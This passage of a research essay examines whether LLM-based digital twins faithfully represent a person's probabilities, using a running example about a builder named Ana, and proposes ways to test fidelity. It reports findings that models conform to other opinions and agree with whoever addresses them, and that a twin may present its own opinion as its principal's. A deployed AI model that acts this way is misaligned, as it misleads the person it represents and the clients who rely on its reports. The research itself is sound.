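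Political scientists have long known that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that mainly those who follow politics closely hold ideologically consistent views. Bang and colleagues conclude that the models simulate a population of ideologues, so even if Ana rarely reads about politics, her twin may hold a party activist's opinions. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with real Americans on 52 attitude questions, partly by measuring how much of the variation in answers a single underlying dimension could explain. They too concluded that simulated people's beliefs are structured differently from real people's.

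Another possible cause is the wording of the questions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) raises the question of whether models infer answers from knowledge of the topic or from something more superficial, such as how similar two questions are in meaning. A model that relied on similarity might assign Ana the same credence for "The job will finish on time" and "The job will finish on budget", even though she knows she meets her deadlines by paying for overtime.

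Making the answers more random weakens the correlations, but it can also make simulated people less consistent than real people, whose unusual combinations of views mostly persist from one week to the next. Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, instructions to hold mixed views, and invented life stories. With one model, Qwen, these methods left the simulated people only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people over ten days. When the researchers made the answers consistent again, the improvement in the correlations disappeared.

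Their solution gives each simulated person permanent quirks, such as little interest in politics or an unusually liberal view on taxes. On one survey, this made Qwen's simulated people 95% as consistent as real ones, with correlations close to the real ones. But the program assigns the quirks at random, without using anyone's answers, so although the simulated group is more believable as a whole, Ana's twin would have quirks that Ana doesn't.

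### Should a twin tidy up its principal's beliefs?

Suppose Ana puts the chance of getting a permit by April at 40% and the chance of starting work in May at 50%. Work can't start in May unless the permit arrives by April, so the second number should not be higher than the first. A twin could raise the first to 50%, lower the second to 40%, or use 45% for both.

There is a good case that this would help Ana. The contradiction may be only a reporting error. Survey researchers often treat an answer as a true value plus random error, and some attribute part of people's apparent inconsistency to that error. If Ana's credence is really 0.45 in both cases and each report was off by 0.05, the tidy version represents her better than her own words do. Like the credences of 0.75 and 0.30 that added up to more than 1, these two expose Ana to a set of bets that would lose her money whatever happened.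 If someone pointed this out, she would probably want to change one of the numbers.

But the twin would have to decide which number to change, and nothing Ana has said settles that. A model that predicts the council will be slow will probably lower the chance of a May start, and so present its own opinion as hers. The change could also make the twin mispredict what she does. If she orders timber because she thinks a May start is 50% likely, a supplier who heard 40% from her twin won't be ready. Ana's numbers also may not conflict, since she could be counting clearing the site as starting work, and that needs no permit.

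The case against making Ana's numbers consistent is stronger when a client asks what Ana thinks. The twin should then give both numbers and say that they conflict, which also warns the client that Ana may not have considered them together. A twin that spends Ana's money needs consistent numbers, but Ana should choose them, just as she would choose a rule for betting when her probability is a range.

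The twin should be careful how it asks Ana about her answers. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. Some had access to AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong. This nearly eliminated their willingness to say "I don't know", even when they hadn't asked for the suggestions. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. If the twin shows Ana a corrected figure and asks whether it is what she meant, she may well say yes even if it isn't. It would do better to show her the two original answers and let her work out which one is wrong.

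## Does the representation keep up when the person changes their mind?

In March, Ana tells an interviewer that there is a 30% chance the region's main timber mill will close this year. Her twin has the interview in its record and gives the same number. In June, a client asks both of them the same question. Ana now says 40%, but the twin still gives 30%.

It looks as if Ana changed her mind and the twin missed it. But people's answers also vary when their views don't. Ana and her twin can also drift apart because a company has replaced the model behind the twin, or drift together because Ana has read the twin's answers and believed them. From March to June, the four cases might look like this:

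| What happened | Ana's credence | Ana's answer | Twin's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana learned something | 30% → 40% | 30% → 40% | 30% → 30% |
| Her answer fluctuated | 30% → 30% | 30% → 40% | 30% → 30% |
| A company replaced the model | 30% → 30% | 30% → 30% | 30% → 40% |
| The twin influenced Ana | 30% → 50% | 30% → 50% | 50% → 50% |

If Ana changes her answer because she learned something, the twin should follow her, but if her answer is only fluctuating, the twin should stay where it is. The client sees only the answers, so it can't tell which has happened. The twin can also influence Ana. If she moves 20 points to match the twin's answer, the gap between them disappears and the twin seems to have improved, even though it is giving the same number as in March.

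### The same starting point, a different update

A twin can match Ana's credence exactly and still fail to follow her when news arrives. Suppose both are at 0.3 when the local paper reports that the mill has stopped taking orders for the autumn. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

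The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the mill will close, divided by its probability if the mill will stay open. Ana and the twin both start at 0.3, which gives odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Ana's ratio is 4, so her odds rise to 1.71 and her credence to 0.63. The twin's ratio is 1.5, so its odds rise to 0.64 and its estimate to 0.39, which is 0.24 below Ana's credence.

The difference arises because the twin underestimates how far Ana trusts the paper. Ana knows the editor, and thinks the paper would print this story 80% of the time if the mill were closing and 20% of the time if it weren't. The twin's figures are 60% and 40%. A note in her record that "Ana trusts the local paper" wouldn't be enough to work out the ratio of her two figures. That ratio can also differ by subject, since she may trust the editor about the mill and ignore him about the council. If she thought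 the owners had planted the story to get a subsidy, her ratio could be below 1, and reading the story would make her less worried.

If a second paper reports the same story and Ana gives that report a ratio of 4 as well, her credence rises from 0.63 to 0.87. But if she realizes that the second paper copied the first, she has learned nothing new and her credence stays at 0.63. So a twin that accurately represented how far she trusts each paper would also need to represent which papers she regards as independent.

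Ana's record may contain some evidence about this. If she gave a probability before and after some earlier report, dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the ratio she applied. Rounding makes the result imprecise. If she went from "30%" to "60%" and rounds to the nearest ten, her credence could have started anywhere from 25% to 35% and ended anywhere from 55% to 65%, so the ratio could be anything from about 2.3 to 5.6. That rules out the twin's 1.5, but not much more. She also may not follow Bayes' rule, in which case the ratio only describes how far she moved that time.

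The twin also has to track what Ana has read. If it searches the web every morning while she spends the week on a roof, it will update on reports she hasn't seen.

### What happens when people and models see other opinions

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) replayed an earlier experiment to compare how people and models revise their beliefs. Participants had read a true or false statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, and rated it from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"). They then saw what some other participants thought of it and could change their own rating. Finally, they chose whose opinions to see in later rounds. The 341 participants each did this three times, which gave 1,023 cases.

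Twelve open-weight models then went through the same steps. Each prompt gave the model one participant's demographics and personality scores, and the opinions that participant had seen.

| Average result | People | Models that answer at once | Models that reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 0 to 4 | 2.25 | 2.55 | 1.45 |
| Social influence | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Distance from the people they chose to follow | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

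Even the best model's first ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with those of the participants it simulated. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models disagreed more often because they were better at recognizing false statements. If so, those models were again answering with what was true instead of what the person believed.

After being shown other people's opinions, the models changed their ratings more than the participants did, and the changes were only weakly related to which participants had changed theirs. "Social influence" in the table is the correlation between how far a rating started from the average of the opinions shown and how far it then moved, both measured with direction. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models than for people, significantly so for eight. The remaining model's changes were almost unrelated to the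 opinions it was shown. Proma and colleagues conclude that models are more conformist than people and connect this with earlier findings that models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them.

That is probably right, but the measure can overstate it. The correlation is between two differences, and the first rating is subtracted in both, so random answers can look like conformity. A first rating that happens to be low will usually be below the opinions shown, and the second will usually be higher even if the model ignores those opinions. A model that picked both ratings at random could have a correlation of around 0.7. These models weren't picking at random, because the second prompt included their first rating and their reason for it, but the researchers had set a high temperature to get varied answers. The second prompt also asked for a rationale "explaining your update", which suggests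 that the model should change its rating.

The models' wrong starting points also affect their updates. If a participant chose 2 and the others averaged 2, she had no reason to move. But if the model had started her at 0, the others' average was two points above its starting rating. Researchers could isolate the update by giving the model the participant's real first rating and asking only what she did next. The model would probably still change the rating too much. That tendency is also why the models in HouseholdBench did worse than the no-change baseline, even though their prompts included people's real earlier answers.

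When choosing whom to follow, the models picked people whose opinions were much like those of the people the participants chose. But seven of the nine models that could complete this step chose people further from their own ratings than the participants did. A twin that gives more weight to other people's opinions than Ana does, and also seeks out more people who disagree with her, would move a little further from her views with every round.

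These twins had thin profiles, and none ran on the strongest commercial models. But larger models didn't consistently do better than smaller ones, so size alone may not solve the problem. If a twin answers Ana's email for her, a client could sway it just by writing, "Surely June is realistic?" Ana has heard that many times and wouldn't change her mind, but if her twin takes it as evidence, it can end up with a credence she doesn't hold.

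### A new answer without a new belief

If Ana's 40% in June is just a fluctuation, a twin that adopts it will be less accurate than one that ignores it. How likely a fluctuation is depends on how much her answers vary when she hasn't changed her mind. Suppose they typically land about 5 percentage points above or below her credence. Two such answers will typically differ by about 7 points, and about one pair in six will differ by 10 points or more. Moving from 30% to 40% is therefore only weak evidence that she has changed her mind.

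The twin shouldn't just keep the old answer, though, because it was equally noisy. How much weight each answer should get depends on how fast opinions on the subject change. If nothing has happened that could have changed Ana's view, the best estimate is the average of the two, 35%. If credences like hers typically move by about 10 points between March and June, the new answer should get five-sixths of the weight, and the best estimate is 38%.

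A third answer helps to separate the two explanations. If Ana says 30% again a week later, the 40% was probably a fluctuation. If she says 40% or 45%, she has probably changed her mind. This works only if she doesn't remember what she said the week before, and people in repeated surveys may remember their earlier answers.

Because people are inconsistent, a perfectly steady twin might look like an improvement. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested whether steadiness is related to accuracy. They ran the same survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with a human sample each time. They also used ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini to produce 21 sets of simulated respondents, and compared 123 survey variables.

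How well the results repeated from week to week depended heavily on how the researchers generated the simulated people. When one prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, the results passed 59% of the consistency checks on average. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75%. Creating a varied set of characters first, then expanding it into a larger sample, raised it to 86%, close to the 87% for the human samples.

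But agreement with the human answers stayed below 50% under nearly all conditions, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved consistency. The simulated samples became about as repeatable as human samples but still gave different results. The more complex results, such as what people thought of the products and how their answers related to one another, were the least repeatable, while demographics and broad preferences were steadier.

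This study compared whole samples and didn't test anyone's twin, so the 87% isn't test-retest agreement for individuals. The lesson still applies to Ana. A company could ask her twin about the mill every week, get 30% every time and report that the twin is reliable, even if Ana had changed her own estimate to 63% in the first week.

### Questions about this month's news

Drift should be worst on subjects where opinion is changing. Most of a model's training text on a subject was written well before the training cutoff. If a scandal broke last week, that text may reflect what people like Ana thought of the mill's owners last year, but not what they think now. Adding the news to the prompt helps only as far as the model can predict how those people will react.

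Pollsters have begun to treat this as a separate problem. Smith and colleagues' Pew study has one chapter on "timely and topical" questions and another on how the results change with the AI model. Separating them makes sense because a twin can fall behind the news if its model isn't updated, and switching to a new model can change its answers even in a week without news.

Elections offer a hard test of current opinion, since the answer doesn't exist when the model makes its prediction. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated surveys with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The simulated surveys missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 percentage points and the polling averages missed it by 6.4. (Both are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.)

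With only 14 races, the gap of 1.9 points could be partly due to chance, and Verasight sells the kind of survey that performed better. The simulated surveys still did fairly well, but that doesn't show that they followed changes of opinion. Most voters support the same party from one election to the next, so a model could come fairly close using years-old information about each state. Testing whether a model keeps up would require looking at the voters who switched.

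### When a company replaces the model

Ana's twin consists of her record and a model that reads it, and only the record belongs to her. In AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, a machine learning researcher points out that companies constantly update their models and that different versions can give very different answers. An update could make Ana's twin suddenly seem more worried about the mill, and she may not hear that the model has changed.

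The evidence that a new model makes the twin better is poor, even though the new model is often better in general. When Morris and colleagues switched to GPT-5, one result, on attitudes to immigration, was off by 11.3 percentage points, although other changes they made may have caused this. But in the inflation study, newer models gave higher figures even though the descriptions of the respondents stayed the same.

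This kind of drift is the easiest to detect, because nobody has to ask Ana anything. Before switching models, the company can give both the same record and the same questions. Any consistent difference in their answers must come from the models. If the old model put the chance of the mill closing at 30% and the new one puts it at 42%, the 12-point difference doesn't reflect a change in Ana's beliefs. The new estimate may be closer to what she believes, but only her own answers can show that.

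The changes will be largest where the record is thinnest, because a model relies most on its defaults there. It therefore helps to store Ana's probabilities as dated numbers outside the model and have the twin quote them when a client asks about one. A new model can then change the twin's guesses about Ana but not the probabilities she gave. Keeping the old model for good would avoid the problem, but the twin's general knowledge would become more outdated every month.

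### When the model changes the person's mind

Ana will probably read some of her twin's answers, if only to check them, and they may affect what she thinks. The effect could be large, judging from experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions nearly ended people's willingness to say "I don't know". The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The model nearly always got these wrong, so people who followed its advice were not relying on a good source.

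In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. A repeat of the experiment gave 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen automatically, and the figures were 35% and 1% when no money was at stake. When people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with AI declined a little more often, but still only 7% of the time.

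One of the experiments also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, it averaged 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. Across the experiments that recorded accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. The advice must therefore have led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than only supplying answers where people had none.

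Film trivia isn't much like a person's own beliefs. Ana can't remember the color of a turtle in a cartoon, but she ought to know better than any model what she thinks about the mill, so she may resist a wrong number. She has no such advantage on a question she has never considered, such as the dairy site, and may mistake the twin's number for a view she already had. Marcoccia and colleagues also tested only bad advice, so the effect of advice that is usually good remains unknown.

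Even mild influence would make the twin look better. Research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite finds that people usually move about a third of the way toward an adviser's opinion. Suppose Ana's credence is 0.3 and her twin puts it at 0.5. If she moves a third of the way each time she sees the number, this is what happens:

| Times Ana has seen the twin's answer | Her credence | Twin's answer | Gap |
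|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The gap has shrunk by 70%, although the twin has no new information about her. In one sense its fidelity has improved, because its number is now closer to what she believes. But a twin is supposed to track its principal's beliefs, and here she has moved toward the twin's number. It's also possible that only her answers have moved. If she says 44% but still orders timber as if the chance of closure were 30%, the twin has become less faithful to the credence she acts on, even though it matches her words more closely.

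There is nothing wrong with Ana taking advice from a good forecaster, but when the advice comes from her twin, she may think the number reflects her own past views. If the number was really the model's default, she is moving toward the typical builder's opinion while believing she is being reminded of her own. Her new answer then goes into her record, where it will count as evidence for the twin's estimate. If thousands of builders did the same, their opinions would grow more alike, and a model that had overstated their similarity would become more accurate without anyone improving it.

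The simplest protection is to ask Ana for her number before she sees the twin's, and to judge the twin against that number. Answers she gives after seeing the twin's are still worth keeping, with a note of what she had seen.

### How often to ask again

Asking Ana again deals with most of these problems, but a twin that asks about everything every week saves her no time. How quickly an answer goes out of date depends on the subject. Suppose again that her answers typically land 5 percentage points from her credence, and that the credence itself wanders by a certain amount each month, as likely up as down. The typical error of relying on her last answer, in percentage points, is then

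√(5² + months × monthly movement²)

| Time since she answered | Moves 1 point a month | Moves 3 points a month | Moves 6 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.1 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 months | 5.3 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 12 months | 6.1 | 11.5 | 21.4 |

When her view on a subject hardly changes, such as whether clients generally pay on time, a year-old answer is almost as good as last month's. Asking her twice in one season and averaging the answers would help more than asking every month just to stay up to date. When her view moves 6 points a month, an answer from last spring is of little use.

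Real beliefs often stay put for months and then jump, so asking on a fixed schedule will usually be too early or too late. The twin would do better to ask Ana when something happens and it can't predict the effect on her beliefs. If her likelihood ratio for the report about the mill could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4, her credence could now be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.63, and a short message is worth the interruption. If the ratio is surely between 0.9 and 1.2, her credence is still between 0.28 and 0.34, and the twin doesn't need to ask.

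Whether the twin needs to ask her also depends on what it is about to do. Suppose it estimates her credence that the mill will close at 0.30 and is typically off by 0.10. If someone offers it an $80 ticket that pays $100 if the mill closes, it can refuse without asking, because her credence is almost certainly below 0.80. If the ticket costs $35, there is roughly a 30% chance that she would want to buy it.

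When the twin does query Ana, it should accept "I don't know" as an answer and include a question about what has happened since last time. If she says that the foreman at the mill told her about the cancelled orders, her new number probably reflects a real change of mind. Her answer also shows that she listens to the foreman, which will help the twin predict how she responds to his next piece of news. If she can't think of anything that has changed, the new number may be a fluctuation, and the twin should give it less weight.

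## How could faithfulness be tested?

Ana can check her twin's number for the mill by answering the question herself. A company that wants to rely on twins needs to know how often their answers match people's beliefs on questions those people have never put a number on. Nobody seems to have published that figure, but researchers could get it from a few hundred volunteers in about four months, mostly with methods that other studies have tried.

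### Collecting the records and the answers

Suppose researchers recruit 300 people. Each person provides a year of emails or messages and records an hour-long conversation about work, money and the news. The researchers keep both the audio and a transcript that includes pauses and fillers. Each participant also recruits a close friend to the study. After that, the researchers add nothing to the record.

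A second team, which hasn't read the records, then writes 40 questions that call for a probability. Some should be on subjects that most of the records cover and some on subjects that hardly anyone mentions, because a record helps mainly with questions close to its topics. Others should be on subjects where the public and the experts disagree, because a person's view is then easier to tell apart from the truth. Questions about future events are especially useful, because no model can have learned the outcomes in training.

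Participants answer alone, on a screen, because people hedge differently for different listeners. They can give a number, a range or "I haven't thought about it". Two weeks later they answer the same questions without seeing their first answers, and say whether they have learned anything relevant since.

Meanwhile, the model predicts the first answers from each person's record. For each question, it gives its best estimate of the person's number, a range with an estimated 80% chance of containing that number, and the probability that the person has no view. The researchers finalize these predictions before looking at any answers.

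Participants shouldn't see the predictions until they have finished, since people tend to move toward a number they are shown. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested digital twins of 88 crowd workers and showed workers the model's prediction only after they had given their own answer. But this check covered only questions on which the model was more than 75% confident. That suits a system that leaves the other questions to the worker, but it would overstate the accuracy of a twin that answers every question.

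The same model should make its predictions four times: with no information about the person, with demographics, with the messages and transcript, and with the audio as well. If adding the audio doesn't reduce the error, the model is getting nothing useful from the voice beyond the words.

### How much of the gap does the model close?

Suppose the model with the full record misses people's numbers by 0.15 on average. Whether that is good depends on how far off a simple guess would be and on how consistent people are. If predicting the average answer for everyone gives an error of 0.20, and people's second answers differ from their first by 0.08, then

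share of the gap closed = (baseline error − model's error) ÷ (baseline error − retest error) = (0.20 − 0.15) ÷ (0.20 − 0.08) = 42%

A score of 0% means that the model did no better than the average answer, and 100% means that it predicted people as well as they repeat themselves. With invented but plausible errors, the full comparison might look like this:

| Prediction | Error | Accuracy (1 − error) | Accuracy ÷ retest accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
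|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own forecast of the event | 0.24 | 76% | 83% | −33% |
| Average answer of the other participants | 0.20 | 80% | 87% | 0% |
| Model with demographics only | 0.19 | 81% | 88% | 8% |
| Statistical model trained on other participants | 0.16 | 84% | 91% | 33% |
| Model with the full record | 0.15 | 85% | 92% | 42% |
| Close friend | 0.14 | 86% | 93% | 50% |
| The person's own second answer | 0.08 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

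The average answer contains no information about the individual, yet it is 80% accurate, or 87% when that accuracy is divided by people's consistency with their own answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that the same division raises the accuracy of twins built from the Twin-2K-500 data from about 0.72 to 0.88.

Each row rules out a different explanation for the model's success. If the model with the full record did no better than the model with demographics, the messages and conversation added nothing. If its estimates were closer to its own forecasts than to people's answers, it was probably giving its own views instead of theirs. The statistical model shows how well a person's other answers predict their answer to a question that hundreds of people have already answered. A twin rarely has that many answers to draw on, so doing worse than the statistical model is a smaller failure than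 doing worse than the average.

A friend's predictions of Ana's probabilities show how hard the task is for someone who knows her. The friend should also give their own probabilities, so the researchers can see whether the friend is predicting Ana's beliefs or assuming that she agrees with them.

The 40 questions have no earlier answers, so the model can't yet be compared with a no-change baseline, which predicts that each person will repeat their latest answer. After three months, the researchers can ask the questions a third time and give the model everyone's previous answers. The model then has to predict the new answers better than the baseline does. No model in HouseholdBench beat this baseline on probabilities.

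As with test-retest agreement, a model can score above 100%. If the random variation in people's answers follows a bell curve, a model that gave their exact credences would have an error of about 0.057 and close 120% of the gap.

The score is also unstable when nearly everyone agrees. On a question with a baseline error of 0.10 and a retest error of 0.08, an improvement of only 0.01 closes half the gap between them, so it is better to average the errors over all questions before dividing. To estimate the margin of error, researchers should repeatedly resample people, keeping each person's answers together, because Ana's 40 answers are not independent of one another.

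### Good scores without information about the person

The choice of baseline can make a model look as if it learned something from a person's writing when it didn't. In the Facebook study by Di Cursi and colleagues, GPT-4's error on the personality trait of openness was 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.68 for a random draw from the population's scores. But two much smaller models had an error of 0.47 without reading any posts. A random draw is an easy baseline to beat because, when scores follow a bell curve, its error is about 40% larger than the error from always guessing the population average.

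The error averaged 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest openness and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest, for whom the random draw would have been more accurate. Most of these Facebook users scored high on openness, so a model that rated everyone as open-minded would do well on average.

Digital twins can reproduce an average psychological effect without predicting how individuals differ. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared people with their twins on 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. One experiment tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins. But among people who had read the same description, the correlation between their answers and their twins' answers was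 0.003, so a twin's answer gave almost no indication of whether the person had answered higher or lower than others.

The median of these correlations across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. Even with that correlation, the twins' predictions would help a survey researcher at most as much as adding about 7% more human respondents. Wang and colleagues point out that human answers can correct the twins' average error but can't supply information about individuals that the predictions lack.

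They also note that randomly reassigning simulated answers among people would leave the average effect unchanged. This suggests a check for our test. For each question, the researchers give Ana's estimate to Ben, Ben's to Carla, and so on, and recalculate the error. If it stays near 0.15, the estimates weren't specific to the people they were made for. A stricter version swaps estimates only between people of the same age, sex, occupation and politics. The error will then rise only if the estimates reflect something about Ana that isn't true of people like her in general.

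*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of fidelity that can be confused in a single score. Individual fidelity is whether each simulated person matches the real one. Marginal fidelity is whether the simulated answers have the same overall spread as the real ones. Structural fidelity is whether the simulated answers are related to people's other characteristics in the same way as the real ones. The researchers used a 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated true and false claims about COVID-19 on a scale from "not accurate at all" to "very accurate". Each person's score was their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The researchers worked from the answers of 74 people and tested their methods on the other 1,392.

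| Method | Structural (1 is perfect) | Marginal distance (0 is perfect) | Individual correlation | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Prompt with five people's answers, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Small model fine-tuned to choose among the ratings | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Adding examples and asking about all the claims at once brought the overall spread much closer to the real one but made predictions about individuals less accurate. A company that chose between the two prompts by marginal fidelity would choose the worse one for Ana. The fine-tuned model did best on three of these measures but had a slightly larger individual error than the prompt without examples.

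Individual fidelity should determine whether a twin passes the test. Marginal and structural fidelity can help explain failures, such as variance compression and stereotyping.

### Does the model know when it is guessing?

A twin that can't infer Ana's view should report high uncertainty about it. A model has *second-order calibration* if its stated uncertainty about a person's credence matches how often it is wrong about that credence. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) defines a similar idea for predictions of events, where the predictor must get both an average and a variance right. We can apply this to twins by replacing the event's true probability with the person's credence.

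In the dairy site example, a model whose best estimate of Ana's credence is 0.5 might put nearly all its probability on values close to 0.5, or split it equally between 0.05 and 0.95. It should give a variance near zero in the first case and about 0.20 in the second. The variance matters because a check of averages alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

The 80% ranges are easy to test because, over thousands of predictions, about 80% of them should contain the number the person reports. If only 55% do, the model is overconfident about what people think. Each range should be for the reported number rather than the person's underlying credence, since rounding and random variation will push some answers outside a range that was right about the credence.

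A model could pass this test by giving a range of 0 to 1 for four questions out of five and an absurd range for the fifth. The researchers can prevent this by also scoring the width of each range. A standard rule for 80% ranges adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the answer falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the model gives 0.1 to 0.4 and Ana says 0.2, its score is 0.3. If she says 0.5, its score is 0.3 + 10 × 0.1, or 1.3. The range from 0 to 1 always scores 1, so it is a good choice only when the model has almost no information about the answer.

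Ranges that are right 80% of the time overall may be right less often for particular people. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows how to get ranges for true probabilities with a guaranteed success rate, but the guarantee holds across a group of cases, not for each case. Suppose a model's ranges contain a person's answer 85% of the time for the 90% of people with typical views, but only 35% of the time for the 10% with the rarest views. The overall rate is still 80%, although the model is badly overconfident about people with rare views.

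The researchers should therefore report the error, the share of the gap closed and the success rate of the ranges separately for people with rare views. Some people's first answers look unusual only because of a slip or a passing mood, and the model shouldn't lose points for failing to predict those. Choosing people by their first answers and scoring the model against their second answers reduces this problem.

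Choi and colleagues repeated their three measures within demographic groups and found that fidelity was worse for some groups. But a demographic breakdown alone would not show how well a model represents someone like Ana, who disagrees with builders of every kind about the rail line.

### Has the model missed something in the record?

If the model's error is 0.15, that may be because the record contains no more information about the person, or because the model failed to use information that was there. We can adapt a test from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) to distinguish between these two explanations.

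One test was designed for a model's own beliefs. A model reads a description of a patient and gives the probability that the patient has a disease. In a separate session, it reads the same description and decides whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or make no diagnosis. If the stated probability captures all the model's information about whether the patient is ill, the decision shouldn't add any. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of having the disease. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than those for whom it rules the disease out, its decisions reflected information missing from the stated probability.

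Statisticians call this a *conditional-independence test*, because it checks whether the decision and the disease are unrelated once we know the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues ran it on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of task and model setup failed. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, they trained one program to predict the disease from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from the probability and the decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama but only 5% for GPT-5 with more reasoning, so the stronger model's probabilities left out fairly little.

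For a twin, the person's number takes the place of the disease, the model's estimate takes the place of the stated probability, and the source text takes the place of the decision. If the text still predicts Ana's number once we know the model's estimate, the model has missed information. The researchers could run the adapted test like this:

1. They train a simple program on 200 participants to predict people's numbers from the model's estimates and ranges. This corrects steady errors, such as estimates that are always 0.05 too high.
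2. They train a second program that also receives features of the record, such as how often the person hedges, what she says about related subjects and how long she pauses.
3. They compare the two programs on the other 100 participants.

If the errors are 0.14 and 0.12, the record contained information that the model failed to use. The features that helped most show what it missed. For example, if pauses helped most, the model needs to make better use of the audio.

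The same method can show what the model relied on too much. The researchers can give the second program the model's own forecast of each event as an extra feature. If people's numbers tend to fall on the opposite side of the model's estimate from its forecast, the estimates lean too far toward the forecasts. A similar pattern with the average view of Ana's demographic group would be a sign of stereotyping.

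The adapted test is less rigorous than the original. Yamin and colleagues proved that any agent in a broad class of roughly rational decision makers would pass the original test if its stated probabilities were its real beliefs. No such theorem covers the twin, and passing is weak evidence of faithfulness. The chosen features may leave out the one remark that matters, or 200 people may be too few for the second program to learn from that remark. A model can also pass because the record contains nothing useful. Even in the original test, an agent that picks both its probabilities and actions at random will pass. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove the stated beliefs than to proving them.

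### Do the estimates behave like the person's beliefs?

A twin can match Ana's numbers for the wrong reasons and then fail when a question changes. Psychologists have a similar worry about questionnaires, and they use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) divides construct validity into two parts. *Construct representation* is whether twins and people produce their answers through similar processes. *Nomothetic span* is whether twins' answers relate to other measures in the same way people's answers do.

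Zhang and Ma's results show why matching answers isn't enough to establish faithfulness. Averaged over 17 tasks, their twins had accuracies of 68% to 72%, but most of the correlations with people's answers on single items were below 0.30. On about half of the tasks, the correlations were no better than chance. The twins also seemed to reach their answers differently from people. One task asked how many African countries there are after mentioning a high or low number, which pulls people's guesses toward it, but three of the models nearly always gave the correct answer, 54. A twin that simply gives the correct answer will match the people who know it, but it will fail to predict how the number affects everyone else's guesses.

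The researchers can test construct representation by randomly varying the wording of a question between participants and checking whether the twins' estimates change as people's answers do. Half could read "How likely is the mill to close?" and half "How likely is it to stay open?" They can test nomothetic span by checking whether people who expect delays also leave more slack in their schedules, and whether the twins' estimates are as strongly related to that slack.

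Pairs of opposite questions also test coherence. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked models for the probability that a label applied and the probability that it did not, which should add up to 1. For Jev, a model designed to return probabilities, the sum was off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was off by 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers read them from its next-word predictions. Repeating the questions showed that random variation would account for only about a fifth of Jev's 0.064.

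People's probabilities for complementary outcomes often don't add up to 1, and a faithful twin's should be off by a similar amount. The researchers should ask each participant the same pairs of questions as the twin and compare how far their sums are from 1. If people's answers vary by 0.08 from one occasion to the next, that variation alone would put a coherent person's sums off by about 0.08. If Ana's sums are off by 0.20, she really is incoherent, and a twin whose sums are always 1 misrepresents her beliefs.

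Conditional questions test whether the twin knows how her beliefs depend on each other. Suppose Ana puts the chance that the mill will close at 0.3, and the chance that timber prices will rise at 0.8 if it closes and 0.4 if it doesn't. Her overall probability of a price rise should be

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

A twin that answers 0.52 whether or not the mill closes matches the person's overall probability exactly, but it is off by 0.28 if the mill closes.

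Finally, the researchers can test updating by giving each person and their twin the same new evidence. They ask the participants for a probability, show a randomly chosen half a report about the mill and the other half an unrelated article, and ask again. The model starts from each person's real first answer and predicts the second. If readers of the report move up by 0.15 on average and the others by 0.02, the report accounts for about 0.13. A model could match the readers' average by adding 0.15 to every reader's first answer, so its predictions are evidence that it captures how Ana in particular responds only if they also identify which readers move more than others.

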